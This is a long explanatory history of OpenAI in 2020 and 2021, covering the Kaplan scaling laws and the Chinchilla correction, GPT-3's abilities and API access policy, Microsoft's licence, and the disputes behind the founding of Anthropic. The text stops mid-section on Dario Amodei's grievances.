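# OpenAI in 2020 and 2021: scaling laws, GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

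## What did OpenAI's scaling laws say, and how well have they held up?

In January 2020, OpenAI researchers published evidence that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, improve predictably as they grow. The paper included formulas for how much a model gains from size, data and computing power, and advice on how large a model to train for a given budget. The formulas have held up fairly well as descriptions, but the advice was wrong, and developers followed it for about two years before a competing laboratory corrected it.

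### OpenAI before 2020

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computers and staff, and that no existing legal form suited both fundraising and their mission. That March, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company with about 100 employees, controlled by the nonprofit's board. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which was 100 times their stake for the first investors, and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI ended the capped returns in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the business is now a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors.

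In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promised to work for AGI that benefits everyone. In the charter's merge-and-assist clause, it also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, the chief executive, expected periods of collaboration with other AGI projects on serious safety problems but did not repeat the promise to stop competing.

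In its charter, OpenAI also predicted that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. The first real case came in February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and released a version with 124 million. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered the delay a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The delay could have provided only limited protection, since by August OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. In November OpenAI released the full version, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse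 so far". Altman has since called the original worry misplaced, but he credits it with leading to the company's later policy of releasing successive systems gradually so that society can adjust.

### What the researchers measured

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It can write by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Its parameters are the numbers that turn the input into those probabilities. During training, the model processes real text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

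A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's test loss from model size, amount of data or compute. Test loss is the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 2.3 means that this probability was about 10% (as a geometric average). Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because human writing is not fully predictable.

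### The three power laws

Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* through OpenAI on 23 January 2020. Kaplan and McCandlish led the work, with guidance from Dario Amodei. The team trained many transformers, the same general type of model as GPT-2. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion, all from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The parameter counts left out the embeddings, a table that converts each token into a list of numbers, which seemed like a technicality at the time.

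The test loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting point.

| What limits the model | Formula for the loss | Fitted constant | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | (N₀/N)^0.076 | 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters | loss × 0.84 |
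| Training data (D) | (D₀/D)^0.095 | 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens | loss × 0.80 |
| Compute (C), spent optimally | (C₀/C)^0.050 | 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days | loss × 0.89 |

A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The parameter law predicts a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and ample data. Making the model ten times larger multiplies the loss by 10^-0.076, or 0.84, which lowers it to 1.93 and raises the typical probability of the right token from about 10% to 14.5%. Returns diminish so steeply that halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times the parameters, or a million times the compute.

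Compute itself follows from the other two quantities. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token that the model processes, which makes 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, and for D tokens

C ≈ 6ND.

A model of 1.5 billion parameters that trains on 131 billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 14 petaflop/s-days.

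A model of a given size can have many narrow layers or a few wide ones. Kaplan and colleagues found that this choice had surprisingly little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. A network of 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer shape. As the models improved on web pages, they improved in parallel on books and Wikipedia articles, which they had not trained on.

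*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Rosenfeld and colleagues with discovering earlier that loss follows power laws in both parameters and data, and Kaplan's team with naming the laws and drawing out their consequences for language models. Kaplan's team tested the parameter law across six orders of magnitude, but the data law across only a little over two, and with a single model shape. They said they had no theory to explain the laws, and warned that without one it was hard to tell when the laws could be trusted.

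### How to spend a compute budget

A developer usually knows in advance how many chips are available and for how long, which determines the compute budget, C. Since C ≈ 6ND, the same budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small one on many. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27. By that estimate, the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about 5.4 times larger on only about 1.9 times as much data. With a hundred times the compute, the factors are about 29 and 3.5.

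The reasoning starts from how the loss falls during training. They fitted it as the sum of two terms,

L = (N₀/N)^0.077 + (S₀/S)^0.76,

where S is the number of training steps. The first term is the loss that would remain after endless training, and the second shrinks as training goes on. At a fixed budget, a model 1% larger can afford about 1% fewer steps. That lowers the first term by 0.077% and raises the second by 0.76%, and the two changes cancel when the second term is about a tenth of the first. So the most efficient course is to stop when the loss is still about 10% above its final level. Researchers at the time typically trained until a model had almost stopped improving. Compared with a run that ends 2% above the final level, the efficient run uses 2.7 times more parameters and 7.7 times fewer steps, and reaches the same loss with 65% less compute.

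*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) concluded that "big models may be more important than big data," and the field acted on it. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says the earlier paper's scaling rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Between 2020 and early 2022, the largest models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

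Kaplan's team had noticed that the rule could not hold forever. It increased training data so slowly as compute grew that, at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, the loss predicted by the compute law would fall below the lowest loss the data law allowed. They expected the breakdown at or before that point, though their estimate of the point could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came close to the estimate in 2021, when it used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days to train a model called Gopher.

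### Loss and particular abilities

None of these formulas predicts what a model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and arithmetic makes up a tiny part of the web, so a model could go from failing at sums to doing them well while the average hardly moved. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to an economy, whose smooth overall growth gives no hint of which technologies lie behind it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from early 2022, argued that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in larger models even though performance on a specific task can change abruptly and is hard to foresee.

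Attempts to forecast task scores from loss have had mixed results. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that scores closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

### The Chinchilla correction

The advice on model size failed first. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate how best to divide compute between model size and training data. They took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, compared models of different sizes trained with the same compute budget, and fitted a formula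 to all the final losses.

| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Data grow as | With ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 5.4× parameters, 1.9× data |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, lowest loss reached | C^0.50 | C^0.50 | 3.2× parameters, 3.2× data |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, identical budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | 3.1× parameters, 3.2× data |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 | 2.9× parameters, 3.5× data |

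All three methods implied that parameters and data should grow about equally. The formula in the third was

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E stands for the part of the loss that no model can remove, the inherent unpredictability of text. Kaplan's basic laws had no such term. The third method's slight tilt towards data was probably an error of fitting, since a 2024 re-analysis by Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, brought the exponent for parameters from 0.46 to 0.51.

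To test the new rule, DeepMind built a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with Gopher's 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. On a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% and did better in 51 of the subjects. It also needed far less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared only two large models, but the margin was wide, and Porian and colleagues note that later work confirmed the advantage. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3, became the usual rule of thumb.

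### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustment at each training step. Two papers from June 2024 found that this accounts for little of it. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so when they measured the loss partway through, the learning rate was still high and the result looked worse than it would have in a short run with a schedule to match. This explanation was plausible, and for two years it was the only one available.

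Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the gap to the embedding parameters, which Kaplan's team had left out of its counts. In a very small model, these make up most of the parameters. With two layers of width 128, one of the shapes in Kaplan's experiments, the embedding table for a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens holds about 6.4 million parameters, and the rest of the network only 0.4 million. In the full-size GPT-2, the table is about 5% of the total. A count that ignores the table therefore grows faster than the model's real size, which exaggerates how quickly models should grow as compute increases. Pearce and Song used DeepMind's loss formula to generate artificial training curves for models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and counted parameters in Kaplan's way. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

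Porian and colleagues went at the problem with more than 900 training runs. First they reproduced the original error. Kaplan's measurements had given an exponent of 0.88 before a correction for batch size (the amount of text processed per step) brought it to 0.73, and their imitation of the uncorrected set-up gave 0.86. Then they removed the suspected causes one at a time:

- Counting the compute of the network's last layer, which Kaplan's team had omitted, lowered the exponent to about 0.70.
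- Shortening the warmup lowered it to 0.60. Warmup is the opening phase in which the learning rate climbs from zero, and Kaplan's lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models had to consume more data than they needed just to get past it.
- Matching the decay of the learning rate to the length of each run, the cause that DeepMind had suspected, lowered it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the batch size and other training settings for each model size gave 0.50 to 0.52, in agreement with DeepMind. These last runs did not lower the learning rate at all.

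The two papers agree that the count was at fault and that learning-rate decay was not the main cause. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence on whether anything else mattered, because they changed real training runs of models with up to 901 million parameters, whereas Pearce and Song relied mainly on simulation and trained no model larger than 5 million. Their reproduction of the mistaken law had the wrong slope even though it fitted its data almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, so a close fit does not make it safe to extrapolate.

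### Scaling laws since Chinchilla

Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla ratio closely either, though for a different reason. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with many users saves money by training a smaller model for longer, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains. Kaplan's team had already noted that smaller models made sense when the cost of use was included. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) puts the median for models with 1 billion to 10 billion parameters at 1,040 tokens per parameter, about fifty times the Chinchilla figure. According to the paper, high-quality text is now scarcer than compute, and developers often train on the best of it several times.

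Researchers still routinely fit curves to small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Huang and colleagues used this method to compare two network designs. Their law, fitted to models of 60 million to 271 million parameters, predicted the losses of a 778-million-parameter model to within 0.3%. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), Zhang, Jin and colleagues used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best benchmark score that models can reach with a given amount of training compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the best score for a given amount of compute kept rising, so compute alone was a poor predictor of how newer models would perform.

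The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the relationship between scale and performance has held across six orders of magnitude of model size and has informed major investment decisions, but is not guaranteed to hold beyond the range already observed. A lower loss also does not ensure a product worth selling. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it improved about as much as the scaling laws implied.

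## What could GPT-3 do, and who controlled access to it?

GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions, do simple sums and write short news stories that readers could barely tell from real ones, often after seeing only a few examples of the task. It did badly at longer arithmetic and at comparing sentences. OpenAI sold access to the model instead of publishing it. Customers used an API, an interface for sending text to a model that stays on the provider's computers, and OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3 and for what. Microsoft was the only other company to obtain the model's code.

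### How OpenAI built it

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues) introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. Dario Amodei designed and led the research, and Kaplan and McCandlish used their scaling laws to help choose the model's size and the amount of data. The team trained eight models of nearly the same design as GPT-2, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. "GPT-3" usually refers to the largest, which had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token.

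Each of the eight models trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled writing of known quality. The team added web pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. It sampled the sources it considered better more heavily relative to their size, so GPT-3 trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times on average but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. About 93% of the words were English.

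The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the compute:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ operations,

or about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The paper's own figure is 3.14 × 10²³, because the exact parameter count was slightly under 175 billion. The test loss kept to the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

By the later Chinchilla rule of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, a model of GPT-3's size would have needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times what it received and seven times everything in the prepared dataset. That would also have taken nearly twelve times the compute. With the compute that OpenAI actually spent, the rule favours a smaller model. Setting D = 20N turns the formula into C = 120N², so

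N = √(3.15 × 10²³ / 120) ≈ 51 billion parameters,

trained on about a trillion tokens.

### Few-shot prompting

Developers at the time usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples and so changing its parameters. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few worked examples in the model's input and the parameters stay as they are. The model simply continues the text. A prompt for translation might look like this:

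```
Translate English to French.
bread → pain
house → maison
river →
```

A model that has picked up the pattern will continue with "rivière". A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only the instruction. For few-shot prompts, Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. On most tasks, larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

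The paper left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one it met in training. GPT-3 must have learned French in training, so the examples in a translation prompt can do little more than show what the user wants. Artificial puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt. In one, the team inserted a random space or punctuation mark between the letters of a word and asked for the original. GPT-3 solved 8% of these puzzles without an example, 45% with one and 67% with many. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, though the team could not rule out that some were in the training data. GPT-3 could almost never work out a word spelled backwards, however many examples it had.

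### Strong and weak results

The scores in this table are for GPT-3 with several examples in its prompt.

| Test | GPT-3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 86.4% | 68.0% for the previous best model |
| TriviaQA: answer trivia questions from memory | 71.2% | 60.5% for the best fine-tuned model |
| Two-digit addition | 100% | about 50% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
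| Three-digit addition | 80.2% | under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% | under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% | under 10% for the 13-billion-parameter model |
| WiC: decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | 49.4% | 50% by guessing, 76.1% for the best fine-tuned model |
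| ANLI, third round: decide whether one sentence follows from another | 40.2% | 33% by guessing |

On LAMBADA, the examples helped by showing that the answer had to be exactly one word. Without them GPT-3 scored 76.2%, which was still a record, and with only one example it scored lower, at 72.5%. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 beat the 68.0% scored by a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents. That system was well ahead of GPT-3 on Natural Questions, whose questions require finer detail from Wikipedia, with 44.5% against 29.9%.

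Arithmetic was the clearest case of an ability that could not be predicted from the smooth fall in test loss. The second-largest model got more than nine in ten three-digit sums wrong, while the largest got most of them right. Memorisation explains little of this, because the team found only 17 of its 2,000 three-digit additions when it searched the training data. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation. Researchers later got better results in mathematics by including the intermediate steps in each example, a technique that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls chain-of-thought prompting.

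WiC and ANLI both require the model to compare two pieces of text. In the first two rounds of ANLI, GPT-3 scored 36.8% and 34.0%, hardly better than guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design was partly responsible, because it reads from left to right and cannot reread the first text after seeing the second. GPT-3 also had trouble with simple physics, such as whether cheese melts in the fridge, and its longer texts sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves.

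These faults were less visible in short texts. In the news experiment, the team had each model write articles of about 200 words for 25 headlines from a news website. For each model, around 80 people in the United States then judged whether a human or a machine had written the articles. They were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. A second experiment with articles of about 500 words also gave 52%. Only 12% of readers recognized the most convincing article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, as machine-written. The participants had only the text to go on, and the team noted that factual errors or automatic detectors could reveal that such articles were machine-written.

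Fine-tuned models still scored higher on most tests. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples per task. That was just ahead of BERT-Large, a much smaller fine-tuned model from 2018 that scored 69.0, but far behind the record of 89.0. GPT-3 was new in that a single model could attempt all these tasks without further training. Participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that this ability came merely from more parameters and data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). But Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told GeekWire that GPT-3 was "not a fundamental advance", since OpenAI had only scaled up existing technology. Brown and colleagues themselves expected scaling up next-token prediction to eventually reach its limits, and proposed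 learning goals from human feedback as one way forward.

### Contaminated tests, bias and misuse

Text collected from the web may include the questions a model is later tested on. OpenAI had tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training data, but a bug left many in place, and retraining would have cost too much. The team therefore rescored GPT-3 on only those questions that shared no long run of words with the training data. In a quarter of the tests, more than half the questions were potentially contaminated, yet most scores barely changed. The LAMBADA score, for example, went from 86.4% to 86.0%. The team put a warning on two results. One was for the Winograd schemas, a pronoun test, which got the warning because 132 of its 273 questions were in the training data. The team dropped several other tests that the training data contained almost in full. The check could miss memorisation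 if the uncontaminated questions happened to be easier, but that is unlikely in so many tests at once.

The paper also measured stereotypes. When the team gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a", it was more likely to continue with a male word than a female one for 83% of 388 occupations. Putting "competent" before the occupation nearly doubled the average skew toward male words on a logarithmic scale, while "incompetent" left it almost unchanged. Words such as "violent" and "terrorism" appeared more often in GPT-3's text about Islam than in its text about other religions. When the team compared races across seven models, the words near "Black" were the most negative in five of them. The team cautioned that this method also picks up words from discussions of subjects such as slavery, and called the whole analysis preliminary.

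To assess misuse, the team watched forums where people discuss disinformation, malware and fraud. After the release of GPT-2, it found much discussion of misuse but few experiments and no successful uses. OpenAI also consulted threat analysts, who saw no change in the behaviour of state-backed groups. One obstacle was reliability, since a propaganda bot that wrote nonsense 1% of the time would still need a person to check its output. The team expected later models to overcome this, and called the news experiment "a concerning milestone".

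### The API

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI opened its API to a limited group of testers, including the companies Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the test would be free for two months. Customers sent a prompt and received a continuation. They could train a model further on their own examples, but they never had a copy of the model.

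OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models:

- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used them anyway. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, far more than any single graphics chip of the time could hold.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse by withdrawing access, whereas it could never recall a published model.

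The last reason was a change from how OpenAI had handled GPT-2, which it eventually released in full. The argument is reasonable, because nobody could list in advance everything people would do with GPT-3. But the first reason would have applied even to a harmless model, so the decision alone does not show how dangerous OpenAI believed GPT-3 to be.

Developers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI asked who would use it, how risky it was and how they planned to prevent misuse. It was most wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Developers could reduce the risk by, for example, having a person check the output or limiting its length and subject. OpenAI said it would cut off customers who used the API for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing, which means faking a grassroots campaign. It also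 chose which academics could study the model and its biases. Tens of thousands applied to a special access programme, which OpenAI started with a very small number of researchers, giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

By March 2021 more than 300 applications used GPT-3, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API*. OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021. OpenAI (2021) attributed the decision to progress with safeguards, including a free content filter and models that followed instructions better. Developers in supported countries could now start experimenting immediately, though OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021) reported that Cuba, Iran and Russia were not supported. OpenAI's rules banned hateful and violent content, malware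 and political campaigning. They also banned adult material, because OpenAI's systems could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

### Microsoft's investment and licence

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. It also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. OpenAI (2019) wrote that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned instead to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. But less than eleven months later it launched the API, and said that having a product had sharpened its focus on general-purpose AI.

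On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3 and build it into its own products. Neither company disclosed the price. OpenAI's announcement (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" and stressed that the deal had "no impact on continued access" through the API. A Microsoft spokesperson explained the term as "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model" (Gizmodo, *Microsoft Lands Exclusive License for OpenAI’s Astonishing GPT-3 Model*). Other companies could still send text to GPT-3 and use the replies, but only Microsoft could work with the model itself. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, confirmed in court in 2026 that OpenAI had kept the right to sell products based on its technology (Piedmont Exedra, *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership*, 2026). In 2021 Microsoft used GPT-3 in Power Apps, its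 tool for building business software, to turn plain English into formulas.

Critics thought the licence broke OpenAI's founding promise to develop AI for everyone's benefit without a need to make money. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that the licence seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had in effect captured the organisation, CNN (2020) reported. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, suggested the name "ClosedAI". Domingos disagreed, arguing that OpenAI had to become more commercial to compete with corporate laboratories.

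Altman made much the same argument to Musk in a private message that came out at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Techyes' *A Musk-Altman spat about Microsoft* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI could not rival DeepMind without "many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft offered the money with the least compromise. He added that OpenAI could still release its own work and would keep offering everyone API access to the most powerful language model in existence.

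This is a better answer to the charge that Microsoft had captured OpenAI than to the charge that OpenAI was no longer open. API customers could use GPT-3, but they could not inspect it or keep running it if OpenAI cut them off. The safety reasons for withholding the model also don't explain why one company should receive it, and Altman defended the deal on financial grounds. In Musk's lawsuit, a jury found for OpenAI and the judge dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

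Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, under an agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud partner and receives a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, but OpenAI can now offer its products through any cloud provider.

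## Why did Dario Amodei and his colleagues leave to found Anthropic?

Dario Amodei and his colleagues believed that larger models would keep getting more capable and would need more work on safety, and by 2020 they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to manage this. Their distrust grew out of disputes over how OpenAI should raise money and whom it should serve, and over rank and credit. Most of the details come from people who spoke to reporters in 2026, after the two companies had become bitter rivals.

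### The departures and the new company

On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. He and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably involve less product development and more research. Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship" with them. Amodei had told staff earlier that month that everyone still shared the goal of safe AGI. OpenAI also put Mira Murati, who had helped lead the API launch, in charge of research, products and partnerships, with safety as a key part of her job.

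The people who founded Anthropic had done much of OpenAI's best-known work on language models.

| Founder | Work at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research, led the work on GPT-3 |
| Daniela Amodei, his sister | Managed engineers and recruitment, co-led the early language-model project |
| Jack Clark | Head of policy |
| Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish | Led the scaling-law study |
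| Tom Brown and Ben Mann | First two authors of the GPT-3 paper |
| Chris Olah | Studied how neural networks work internally |

Sources differ on how many people founded Anthropic and how many left OpenAI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists seven co-founders, the Amodeis and five others. Wikipedia's *Anthropic* lists eight, including Mann. The number who left OpenAI depends on the date. Kevin Roose, who interviewed more than 150 people for a September 2026 article in The Atlantic, wrote that seven people resigned together at a staff meeting in December, according to 龙's Chinese summary, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*. The Wall Street Journal, in a March 2026 article that To Vima republished, reported that the Amodeis and nearly a dozen others left within weeks.

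The group set up Anthropic in early 2021 as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Such a company can make unlimited profits, but it must balance them against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's first certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), committed it to developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity".

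Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021 "to build more reliable, general AI systems", according to the announcement's title as listed in a bibliography by Gwern. According to 龙, Amodei was then planning a laboratory of about 50 people and thought building AGI would cost about $10 billion. The first round would have covered just over 1% of that.

### What each side has said

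Amodei explained why he left in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). He said a group within OpenAI held two beliefs more strongly than most of their colleagues. One was that models would keep improving with more compute, with "almost no end to this". The other was that compute alone would not give a model the right values, so developers also had to work on alignment. Its members trusted each other and wanted to work together.

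Amodei appears to have taken the danger seriously well before he left. Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a translation of an article in The Information, reports that his safety team worried GPT-3 might amount to AGI before OpenAI had begun to train it, and that this worry delayed Microsoft's $1 billion investment by several months. GPT-3 turned out to be nowhere near AGI, but the team probably believed the risk was real, since it held up such a large investment over it.

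Besides these two beliefs, distrust of OpenAI's leaders helps explain why the group left. The beliefs alone do not explain why it had to leave, since OpenAI was also building larger models and Altman called safety "a company-wide priority". Roose reports that Amodei saw Altman as a two-faced manipulator and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI who became its president, as reckless and hungry for power. Amodei kept notes of occasions when he thought Altman had misled him. The New Yorker obtained memos by Amodei and by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and described them as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Sutskever's complaints carry some weight because he was not an ally of Amodei, who had also objected to Sutskever's leadership.

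OpenAI's 2020 announcement reasonably described the split as a difference of emphasis between products and research. Murati argued that putting models into products gave OpenAI experience with safe deployment, so commercial work could also serve safety. Brockman also saw a difference over openness. The Journal reports that in 2016 he argued for telling the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei preferred to tell the government first. At OpenAI, Amodei later wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed out printed copies. Z Finance recounts that he also made much of his team's code private while OpenAI still encouraged staff to share their research. Colleagues could reasonably have found this secrecy divisive.

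The politeness of the 2020 statements is weak evidence that the split was friendly. According to 龙, the separation terms forbade each side to criticise the other in public. Those terms may also have affected what Amodei was willing to tell Fortune in 2023.

The Journal added a third explanation, that the founders left over "power and credit" and personal grievances. Its reporter Keach Hagey did not mean it to replace the safety explanation, for which she also found plenty of evidence, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*.

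### The plan to offer AGI to governments

In 2017 OpenAI needed money because Elon Musk, its main backer, was withdrawing. Amodei had hired an adviser on ethics and policy, who suggested that OpenAI could coordinate AI companies, and eventually governments, to prevent an arms race. According to the Journal, Brockman saw this as a way to raise money and proposed selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, to avoid upsetting the balance between them. Amodei thought that selling AGI to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered resigning.

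Roose reports, citing five people with knowledge of the plan, that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to auction rights to OpenAI's future technology. They reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI away from private companies, so OpenAI might as well sell it early and use the money. In a December 2017 email, Amodei objected that the plan would intensify an arms race, might lead to human rights atrocities and would destroy OpenAI's moral legitimacy. 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another summary of the article, says the leaders had first imagined an alliance of countries that would develop AGI together and share the benefits. According to Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, The New Yorker also reported the plan and traced it to Brockman.

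An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had "never" considered selling AGI to any country. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia* (2026) describes the plan as one for access to future AGI, and a company could sell priority access without selling the system. Three news organisations reported that the leaders discussed something like this, although they may have relied on some of the same people. Amodei's email also dates from the time. Since OpenAI dropped the idea and Amodei stayed for another three years, the episode better explains his distrust of Brockman and Sutskever than the timing of his departure.

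### Altman's promises, Microsoft and the customer lists

Amodei already had another grievance against Brockman and Sutskever. In 2017 Musk asked them to list what every employee had contributed, and OpenAI then dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff. One of the people dismissed later co-founded Anthropic. The Journal reports that Amodei found the dismissals needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised this. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men that they could fire him as chief executive if he did a bad job. The two promises did not strictly contradict each other, but the power to fire Altman would give Brockman and Sutskever some control over him.

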